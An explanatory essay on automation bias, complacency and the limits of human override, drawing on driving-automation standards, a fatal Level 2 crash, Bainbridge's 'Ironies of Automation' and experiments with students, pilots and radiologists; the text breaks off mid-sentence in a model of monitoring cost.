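# Automation bias and the limits of human override in autonomous systems

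## What a human override requires

Many automated systems are claimed to be safe partly because a person can step in when they fail. In a human override, a person stops, corrects or replaces what an automated system is doing. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself and automatically holding a speed of 74.7 mph in the centre lane of a Texas highway when it came up behind a stationary Honda. The car ahead had just changed lanes sharply to avoid the Honda, and the Ford's driver was responsible for doing something similar. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the car before the impact, which killed the Honda's driver.

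The Ford's driver had a brake pedal and a steering wheel within reach the whole time, but access to the controls is only a small part of an override. The driver also has to notice the need to intervene, understand it and choose a response while there is still time to act.

### Forms of override

Overrides differ in who has to notice that one is needed. A driver supervising an automated feature has to notice without any prompt and then correct what the car is doing. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard whose terms carmakers and US regulators use, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. When the system lets the gap close in a bend, the driver notices and brakes.

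In a takeover on request, the system detects that it is reaching its limits and signals that the driver must resume control. The SAE standard uses the term "request to intervene" for this signal, but researchers mostly write "takeover request".

With a veto, the system proposes a course of action and a person accepts or refuses it before it goes ahead. The physical act may be a single keypress, so nearly all the difficulty lies in judging the proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, impairs that judgement.

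People can also stop a machine from a distance. In another of SAE International's examples, a driver stands outside a car that is parking itself and holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog walks into the car's path, the driver lets go and the car stops. The car moves only while the driver keeps pressing, which is an unusual advantage. On a highway, by contrast, the automation keeps running if the driver does nothing.

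In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes over a wireless link and has the authority to overrule the automation. The standard distinguishes this from remote assistance, in which the distant person only supplies information or advice. For example, when a driverless car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and clear the car to go on. Since the car is already stopped, a slow answer mostly just delays the trip. A remote driver in moving traffic has to react quickly, and the wireless link adds its delay to the driver's own reaction time.

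### The driver's job at Level 2 and at Level 3

The SAE standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could). The most important boundary for overrides is between Level 2 and Level 3.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times because the feature can recognise and respond to only some of what happens there. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, states that a person using such a feature is driving, even with both feet off the pedals and without steering. The Ford in Texas was at Level 2. Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, which made driving feel different, but they still had to watch the road.

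At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the driver need only respond to a request to take over. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "system drives". The Level 3 driver may stop watching but must stay receptive, in the way that a person can notice a fire alarm ringing without having watched it, as SAE International explains. The system must make the request early enough for the driver to respond properly, and it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards.

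A Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road, but must respond to takeover requests and also to some evident failures that come without one. SAE International expects the driver to feel the car pull to one side after a tyre bursts and steer it onto the shoulder, but not to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. Cases between these two examples leave much room for disagreement about what a driver who is allowed not to watch should have felt or heard.

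At Level 4 and above, the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so safety no longer depends on anyone in the car taking over.

These levels describe the division of labour that the manufacturer intends. SAE International states explicitly that no test can establish a feature's level, and that a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still the person who must take over. Similarly, a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 or Level 2 is still the driver. A feature's level therefore specifies who should act, but not whether that person is able to do so.

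### The chain of an intervention and its deadline

Every override has to pass through the same links. The person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act, and the action must then take effect. Accounts of driving divide the process in similar ways. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a paper on drivers' readiness to take over, names regaining awareness of the situation, interpreting the request and getting back onto the controls. Write $t_n$, $t_u$, $t_d$, $t_a$ and $t_e$ for the time each link takes, and $T$ for the time available. The override succeeds only if

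$$t_n + t_u + t_d + t_a + t_e < T.$$

Adding up the links is a simplification, because they overlap. A driver can take hold of the wheel while still working out why it is necessary. For that reason, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input, not to the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel. They treat this interval, which covers the first four links, as the minimum a system must allow. The manoeuvre must fit into the time that remains.

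The definition of $T$ depends on the form of override. After a takeover request, $T$ is the time budget, which runs from the request to the point where the system can no longer handle the situation. For a veto, $T$ ends when the proposal goes ahead. At Level 2, $T$ starts when the hazard first becomes visible, even if no one is looking.

At 74.7 mph a car covers about 33 metres every second. If its driver brakes hard, at a steady 7 metres per second squared (roughly what a dry road permits), the car needs about 80 metres to stop. Braking must therefore begin while the obstacle is still 2.4 seconds away at the original speed (in general $v/2a$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration). If the obstacle comes into view five seconds ahead, the driver has 2.6 seconds to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and move a foot to the brake, and a three-second look at a screen takes longer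 than that. Steering round the obstacle can take less room than stopping at such speeds, if the next lane is free, and the car in front of the Ford escaped that way.

Different human limits affect different steps of an override. People miss problems partly because watching a system that rarely fails is dull, and partly because of complacency, which means checking the system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. A takeover request largely solves this, but only for problems the automation detects. In a silent failure, the automation neither detects nor announces the problem, so the driver has to find it alone. The Texas crash was close to a silent failure. Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, because Ford feared it would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake unnecessarily. It therefore had no fault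 to report.

Understanding depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, making sense of them and foreseeing what comes next. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the psychologist Mica Endsley's model, in which each stage builds on the one before, so a driver who has not seen the cars alongside cannot predict what they will do. People who are out of the loop, meaning that they no longer follow the task closely enough to resume it well, have to start again at the first stage. They also need to know what the machine can and cannot do. The Ford's manual warned in general terms about the limits of the cruise control, but the NTSB found that it did not specifically mention the limit on responding to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

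How much situation awareness helps a driver take over depends on the response measured. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness were quicker to look back at the road and to press the switch for manual mode. After the analysis controlled for another factor, however, awareness explained little additional variation in how soon drivers made their first deliberate input. A driver can evidently be quick in the early steps of a takeover and slow in the later ones.

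Deciding whether to intervene is harder for a driver supervising an automated car than for an ordinary driver, because the supervisor must also judge whether the car has detected the obstacle and is about to brake. Waiting to find out uses up the time in which an override would have worked. Lack of recent practice also makes the driver's steering and braking clumsier, and correcting those inputs takes more time.

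When an override takes effect also depends on the system's designer. Up to Level 3, the automation must release control as soon as the driver demands it. At Level 4, it may delay the handover, for instance in a tight curve or in a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver to manage. SAE International permits the delay because an instant handover could cause a crash.

### Bainbridge's argument

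The best-known argument for expecting trouble along this chain, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is much older than automated cars. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and similar process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Her paper is barely five pages long. It draws on other researchers' published findings, with no new experiment, to work out what they imply for someone whose job is to watch a machine and take over from it.

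In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge points out that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove that person from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have planned any support. These tend to be the difficult ones. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already and the plant needs unusual handling, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

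Automation takes away the practice through which people acquire and keep such skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay with disuse, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. If the plant responds oddly in an emergency, that operator must also work out whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was a bad one. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often and do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

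Operators of automated systems lose both years of practice and recent contact with the process. Lisanne Bainbridge notes in "Ironies of Automation" that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation hasn't had that time and has to decide on minimal information.

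Automation replaces the operator's lost tasks with monitoring, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

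Lisanne Bainbridge's objection to monitoring goes beyond operator fatigue. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. Operators therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds an operator can reject its answer. This problem affects the veto more than any other form of override, and better eyesight or longer training would not solve it.

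She concludes from these premises that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone already in active control could perform. The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge reports simulator work in which an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit, although people did better by hand when there was only one thing to control. She also quotes a 1972 observation that operators left control to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. People do override machines, then, but some of their overrides come when they have the least attention to spare. Almost three decades after her paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to look for ironies on her list that persist, in *The ironies of automation...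 still going strong at 30?*.

For cars, the argument about lost manual skill is probably weaker than the one about time, at least for now, because the owner of a Level 2 or Level 3 car still drives part of nearly every trip by hand. But a driver gets no half hour to settle in, and few drivers ever get the simulator practice in handling failures that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators whose jobs demand fast reactions.

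In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that a person can work out what is happening and shut a process down if it can safely run on for several minutes. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, an automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A stationary car in a fast lane at night comes close to that description. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to react in such conditions.

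## Automation bias and how it is measured

Bainbridge doubted that an operator could have good grounds for overruling a computer that the plant's owners had bought because it judged better than people. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, set out to measure how often people accept a wrong automated answer when the evidence against it is on their screen. They called this tendency automation bias.

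### What counts as automation bias

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The errors come in two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, like a driver who overlooks a stationary car because no warning sounded. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary evidence, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a fire message even though the other instruments read normal.

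Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an error as automation bias only if the person had evidence available against the automated output. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if no such evidence is available. By this test, someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer is misinformed rather than biased if nothing available to them could settle the question.

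The same paper separates weak automation bias, in which the person never consults evidence that was easy to reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees the evidence and follows the aid anyway. The weak form looks like carelessness, and getting people to look at the evidence can correct it. That remedy can't correct the strong form, which looks like deference to the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, since an operator with no time to check has not preferred the aid to the evidence. This exclusion seems right for assigning blame, but it matters less for deciding whether a human veto makes a system safe, because a wrong approval does the same damage whatever kept the person from checking.

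Automation bias shows in what people do, which distinguishes it from trust, an attitude. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone can distrust an aid and still follow it because checking is tedious.

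Complacency describes how a person monitors a system, and it can last for months without causing an error if nothing goes wrong. Researchers disagree about how far it overlaps with automation bias, and Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable. The distinction is useful here because a person can check an aid's output every time and still defer to it.

Relying on an aid is not bias if the aid's record justifies it. If an aid errs once in 10,000 cases, an error does little harm, and a check takes five minutes, a sensible person will follow the aid without checking and will occasionally be wrong. A single error therefore can't show that someone is biased. To show bias, researchers need to know how the same people, or similar ones, would have done without the aid.

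### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka describes the experiment more fully in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each worked alone with a joystick and a box of buttons, in front of a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they had to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol. In another, a square moved slowly across a map, and they had to press a red or a blue button as it passed coloured triangles. A third quarter showed gauges that occasionally moved into a red zone, and the students then had ten seconds to press the right button.

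For half the students, the fourth quarter displayed messages from an automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. The eight trials lasted a little more than eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid gave no prompt for six of these events and a wrong prompt for another six.

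Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65%, although the instruments that they knew to be perfect contradicted the aid. Only one student followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six. (In its discussion, the NASA report also gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the unprompted events. That does not fit an average of 2.44 misses, and the number has probably strayed from the commission errors.)

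Boredom alone can't explain why the aided students missed 41% and the unaided students 3%, because both groups did the same monotonous work for the same length of time. Overconfidence in the aid's reliability does not explain the difference well either. The aid gave correct notice of 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed 81%, so they followed it even though they believed it failed about three times as often as it did.

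Students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy, or felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, tended to make more errors, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.66. But Skitka asked about these beliefs only at the end, so some students may have been describing what they had just done rather than why they did it. The aid did not free their attention for other work. Students with the aid were no better at tracking the circle than those without it, and they rated the task as equally hard.

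### An aid that helps on average and harms where it fails

Accounts of this experiment differ on whether the aid helped. According to the abstract of Skitka and colleagues' paper, students without the aid outperformed those who had it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result to the industry as a warning about cockpit design. In the NASA report, however, students with the aid did better across the 100 events overall. The averages in that report make it possible to distinguish the events on which the aid helped from those on which it did harm.

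| Events | Number | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt from the aid | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| No prompt from the aid | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Wrong prompt from the aid | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided students' score on the wrong-prompt events comes from subtracting their other scores from their total. They were probably credited with all six automatically, since without the false prompt there was nothing to get wrong. Skitka also counted any response to an unprompted event, as a sign that the student had noticed it, but counted only correct responses to the 88 ordinary events. This difference in scoring may be why the unaided students appear to do so much better on the unprompted events than on ordinary ones of the same type.

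To write the comparison in general form, let $p$ be the share of cases in which the aid fails, either by giving wrong advice or by giving none when it should. Let $a_r$ and $a_w$ be people's accuracy with the aid when it is right and when it fails, and let $b_r$ and $b_w$ be the accuracy of people without the aid on the same two sets of cases. The aid raises average accuracy if

$$(1-p)(a_r-b_r) > p\,(b_w-a_w).$$

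For the students, $p$ is 0.12. The aided group did 12.7 percentage points better on the cases that the aid got right and 51.6 points worse on the cases where it failed. Weighted by how often each kind of case occurred, the gain is 11.2 points and the loss is 6.2, for a net gain of 5 points. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gain and loss would have balanced at a failure rate of about 20%. That assumption is doubtful, because people who meet more failures may well check more.

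The best simple measure of automation bias is $b_w-a_w$, the accuracy that people lose when the aid fails. It requires an unaided group. Comparing the same aided people's accuracy with right and with wrong advice, $a_r-a_w$, does not require an unaided group, but it counts errors that the aid did not cause, because automated aids tend to fail on hard cases that people would often have got wrong by themselves. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random which cases receive wrong advice.

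None of this is weighted by stakes, so a late press of a radio button counts as much in the table as an overheating engine. An aid with a better average can still be worse if its failures fall on the events that matter most.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Students with ten minutes of practice may not have known better. Aviation Today describes trials in which Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that alerts the crew to engine trouble falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose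 a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots had endorsed the rule they broke, so they must have known it. It is less clear why they broke it. They may have trusted the computer too much, but Aviation Today suggests self-doubt as another explanation. Pilots who have not been following events closely may suspect that they have fallen behind before they suspect the equipment.

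An earlier experiment, by Mosier and others in 1992, had a comparison group. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots who received this advice, 75% followed it, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The difference, $b_w-a_w$ in the terms used above, was 50 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the automated group would have attributed all 75 points to automation bias, although a quarter of pilots made the mistake without automated advice.

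Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. In the 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Years of flying with reliable equipment may have taught them that the absence of an alert meant nothing was wrong, but the result does not establish that.

### Partners and accountability

To test whether a second crew member reduces errors, Skitka had 144 students do the same flight task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the circle and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than students working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants on average missed 1.85 of six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of six wrong prompts.

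One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Another is the multiplication problems. A partner who only had to watch might have done better, though few real co-pilots have nothing else to do.

When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it had no significant effect on their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots, found that participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. Because this feeling was not randomly assigned, it may not have caused the difference. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. If so, an airline telling its pilots that they are accountable would probably have little effect.

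### Doctors and other users of AI advice

A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, including detecting cancer in scans and interpreting heart traces. Early accounts had attributed the bias to divided attention, because pilots and the students in NASA's task had several jobs at once. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the harder it is to verify an aid's output, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

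Mammograms are hard to verify in this sense. In 2023, Dratsch and others gave radiologists wrong recommendations from a decision-support system while they read mammograms. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and less experienced readers were more likely to follow it, the reverse of the pattern among pilots. Radiologists have no equivalent of the students' infallible gauges. The evidence against the wrong advice is in the image, and reading the image is the skill that the advice is meant to support. Researchers therefore can't easily tell from a single wrong diagnosis whether the reader deferred to the system or found the image ambiguous, so the unaided baseline matters even more than in a cockpit.

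Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies, published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. The studies suggest that several factors besides trust and workload influence automation bias, including the user's professional expertise, the user's understanding of AI, and the effort that verification takes. Romeo and Conti searched for papers that mention automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, and excluded preprints and conference papers. Papers on experiments in which people handled wrong advice well might not use those terms, so the review may well over-represent studies that found a problem.

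Language models widen the range of possible omission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a security analyst who relies on an AI assistant to summarise intelligence reports. If the summary leaves out a warning, an analyst who reads only the summary will miss it, even though it is in the original reports. An experimenter could measure this as Skitka did, by giving one group the reports alone, another an accurate summary and a third a summary with a deliberate omission. The third group would also need access to the originals, and the experimenter would need to record who opens them, to distinguish people who never looked from people who looked and deferred to the summary.

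### Why approval rates prove little

Software agents that write code or operate a computer often ask the user to approve an action before they carry it out, which gives the user a veto of the kind described earlier. A developer can easily count how often users approve, but a very high approval rate does not by itself show that they have stopped paying attention.

The approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer catches harmful actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves 98% of the total. Another reviewer approves all 20 harmful actions and rejects 20 harmless ones because their descriptions look odd. This reviewer gives no protection but also approves 98%.

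Telling the two apart requires knowing which actions were bad. A developer could plant some harmless but plainly wrong proposals among the real ones and compare how often users reject the planted ones and the good ones. Records of whether users opened the relevant file before answering would help separate weak bias from strong. A user who approves everything unread may be acting reasonably if bad proposals are very rare and every action is easy to undo, but the same habit is a serious problem when the agent can delete data or send money.

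### Instructions, explanations and transparency

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. In her experiment with pairs, Skitka also varied the training. One group of students learned that they could verify the aid's prompts against the gauges and the map, while a second group learned that they had to. A third group was also told to verify the prompts, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every prompt.

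Neither the word on the screen nor simply ordering students to verify made a difference. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for those who could verify but didn't have to and 3.31 for those who had to. This was an improvement, but they still followed 43% of the wrong prompts shortly after being taught the danger of doing so. No form of training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that people can check the instruments when a wrong prompt appears, but would have to watch them throughout to notice that a prompt is missing.

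Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user has a bad attitude, to be corrected with training or a new procedure, and these do not address all the causes of the errors. The word remains common. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. But they look for its causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users, which partly answers the objection.

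One design remedy is to have an AI system explain its recommendations. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or even too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A plausible explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, and it gives the user evidence of the error only if it points to something they can check independently.

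Transparency, meaning displays that show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, has a better record. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. In six of them, participants judged proposals, such as plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. A typical experiment compared a plan shown alone, a plan shown with the system's reasons, and a plan shown with its reasons, forecasts and uncertainties. In one of these, people with more information accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, and a similar study found the same. This is much better evidence than a rise in average accuracy or reported trust, because it counts right and wrong proposals separately.

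Transparency did not always help. In one of the experiments on proposals, participants responded more slowly when they had more information. Licensed operators in a simulated nuclear plant responded faster when something went wrong if displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. But when an automated agent ran a start-up of the whole plant, separate displays of its activities did not clearly help the operators deal with faults, and the operators detected fewer deviations in the process and verified less. Perhaps the agent's display drew their eyes away from the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that 12 of the 17 studies did not use experts as participants, and that samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

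The form of the advice also seems to matter. According to work by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, the bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when users aren't shown the aid's confidence level in each case. For example, a pilot who sees a report of high temperature in the left engine still has to work out what to do, while one who sees a recommendation to shut the engine down only has to accept or reject it.

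### Exposure to failures and a first judgement

Trainers can also let people experience the aid's failures before they depend on it. Romeo and Conti report that failures, particularly the first, can significantly erode trust, so trainees who have experienced some should be more willing to check. But people who have seen an algorithm err sometimes reject its advice even when it outperforms them. And while lower trust may be necessary for checking, it was not enough for Skitka's students, who followed most of the aid's wrong prompts even though they already believed it failed about one time in five.

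Other proposals slow the decision down. Jovchevski and colleagues favour what they call epistemic friction. They propose "reflection machines", which are meant to make users think a decision over, and "defeaters", a philosophical term for information that undermines the grounds for a belief. They expect these tools to reduce both weak and strong automation bias. Strong bias is harder to reduce because the user has already seen contrary evidence and set it aside.

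A related idea is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A radiologist would write down a diagnosis, see the recommendation, and then decide. This gives an unaided answer for every case, so a hospital could count how often doctors abandon a right answer for a wrong one and how often they do the reverse. But it might backfire, because committing to an answer first could make people more confident in it. Romeo and Conti describe research on confirmation bias in which people who were very confident in their own judgement relied too much on models that agreed with them and too little on models that could have corrected them.

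A first judgement also takes time and requires a definite question. A doctor reading a scan has both, but a driver whose car has given no warning of the obstacle ahead has no definite question to answer and perhaps two or three seconds to act.

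## Complacency, vigilance and being out of the loop

A driver whose car gives no warning can catch a failure only by already watching for it, and people are bad at this kind of watching. They detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. When a system rarely fails, they also shift their attention to other work that obviously needs it, and this can turn into complacency. People who stop controlling a process also lose track of what it is doing and, over months, lose some of the skill they need to run it.

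These problems call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them. A break may restore a tired operator's attention, but it won't restore the manual skills of a pilot who has hardly flown by hand for a year.

### Detection falls with time on watch

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth, whose experiments Bainbridge cited, studied how long a radar operator could usefully watch for faint echoes. His "clock" was a blank dial with one pointer that moved one small step every second. About a dozen times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the watcher had to press a key. Over a two-hour watch, people missed noticeably more double jumps in the second half hour than in the first, and slightly more after that.

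Trust in automation and distraction by a second task can't explain the decline in Mackworth's watchers, because they had neither. A similar decline occurred in a simulated partially automated car, where people watching for hazards that the automation might not handle spotted fewer of them as a 40-minute drive went on. They did worse when the monitoring was more demanding, and they described the work as stressful.

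One explanation is that sustained watching depletes a limited supply of attention. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that attentional capacity shrinks to fit a low workload, so a person with little to do has less attention available when demand suddenly rises. Depletion would call for breaks and an easier display, while shrinking capacity would call for giving the person monitoring more to do. The driving result fits depletion better, since harder monitoring lowered detection, but it doesn't show what happens when an underloaded driver suddenly has to steer.

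### Mind wandering

Time on watch also changes what people think about. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 16 people supervise an autopilot as it steered an unmanned aircraft round obstacles on a radar screen. Participants clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre and had to order an emergency descent if the autopilot turned the wrong way. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose wrongly at 27 of 67 groups of obstacles in one session and at five in the other.

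About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about where their attention had just been. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability had no detectable effect on how often their minds wandered, although they trusted the error-prone autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise. These results look more like the vigilance decrement than the effect the researchers had expected, which was that a reliable autopilot would make people complacent and let their minds wander. However, an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a modest effect of reliability.

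Participants rated the task as less demanding and had smaller pupils when their minds wandered. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as disengagement from the task.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew a simulated approach to landing and reported their thoughts when asked. The pilots were more prone to think about unrelated matters with more automation and when they did not have to act on the system. Much of the attention that automation freed went to these thoughts rather than to planning ahead, the benefit usually claimed for cockpit automation.

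### Attention moves to the work that needs it

The first laboratory evidence of complacency came from a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people track a target and manage fuel by hand over four half-hour sessions, while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

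After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. People who did the monitoring task by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions, according to Gouraud and colleagues' 2017 review. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability.

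That last result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. If boredom alone had caused the missed failures, people with nothing else to do should have missed them too. The participants seem to have given the automated task less attention because two manual tasks were competing for it.

It is less clear how much the complacency depended on the automation being good. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises the 1993 result as complacency that was greatest when reliability was high and constant. But the constant condition also included consistently poor automation, so predictability may have mattered as well as quality. Even the better automation failed far more often than an airliner's equipment does. Rarer failures probably make people check less, but this is hard to test in half-hour sessions, because at a realistic failure rate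 almost none of them would include a failure.

Other laboratory tasks have not produced the effect. In a simulated air traffic control task from 1989, people watched for conflicts between aircraft with a computer aid that occasionally failed. They were no less alert than people without the aid, and no worse at detecting the conflicts it missed.

Eye tracking supports the idea that complacency involves a shift in attention. Merritt and colleagues describe experiments in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency, so people can evidently keep attending to their manual tasks even with the display in front of them.

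### Complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects

Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate because, as Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre of both. Complacency shows up when a person supervises an automated process alongside other work, and automation bias when a person takes advice from an automated aid. In both cases, the person pays too little attention to the information that would expose the automation's error.

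Skitka's students illustrate the overlap. A student who missed a gauge event that the aid had not flagged, because he had stopped looking at the gauges, made an omission error and was arguably complacent too. Commission errors are harder to explain as complacency, because some people see the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. Inattention can explain some of these errors, since people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows, but it does not explain a radiologist who studies the image, doubts the recommendation and defers to it.

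Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that both effects occur in experts as well as novices, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Training did, however, reduce commission errors among Skitka's student participants.

### When looking rarely is correct

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki questioned the assumption behind all of this, that people look too rarely. They argued that looking rarely at a reliable system may be the right thing to do, because it leaves more attention for other jobs. A missed failure does not prove complacency, just as a single error does not prove automation bias. To show complacency, researchers need a standard for how often the person should have looked and evidence that the person looked less often.

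A simple model shows what such a standard involves. Suppose that failures arise at an average rate $\lambda$, that a failure costs $c$ for every hour it goes unnoticed, and that each look costs $k$, because other work suffers. Someone who looks at regular intervals of $\tau$ leaves a failure unnoticed for $\tau/2$ on average. The total cost per hour is then

$$\frac{k}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda c\,\tau}{2},$$

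which is lowest when

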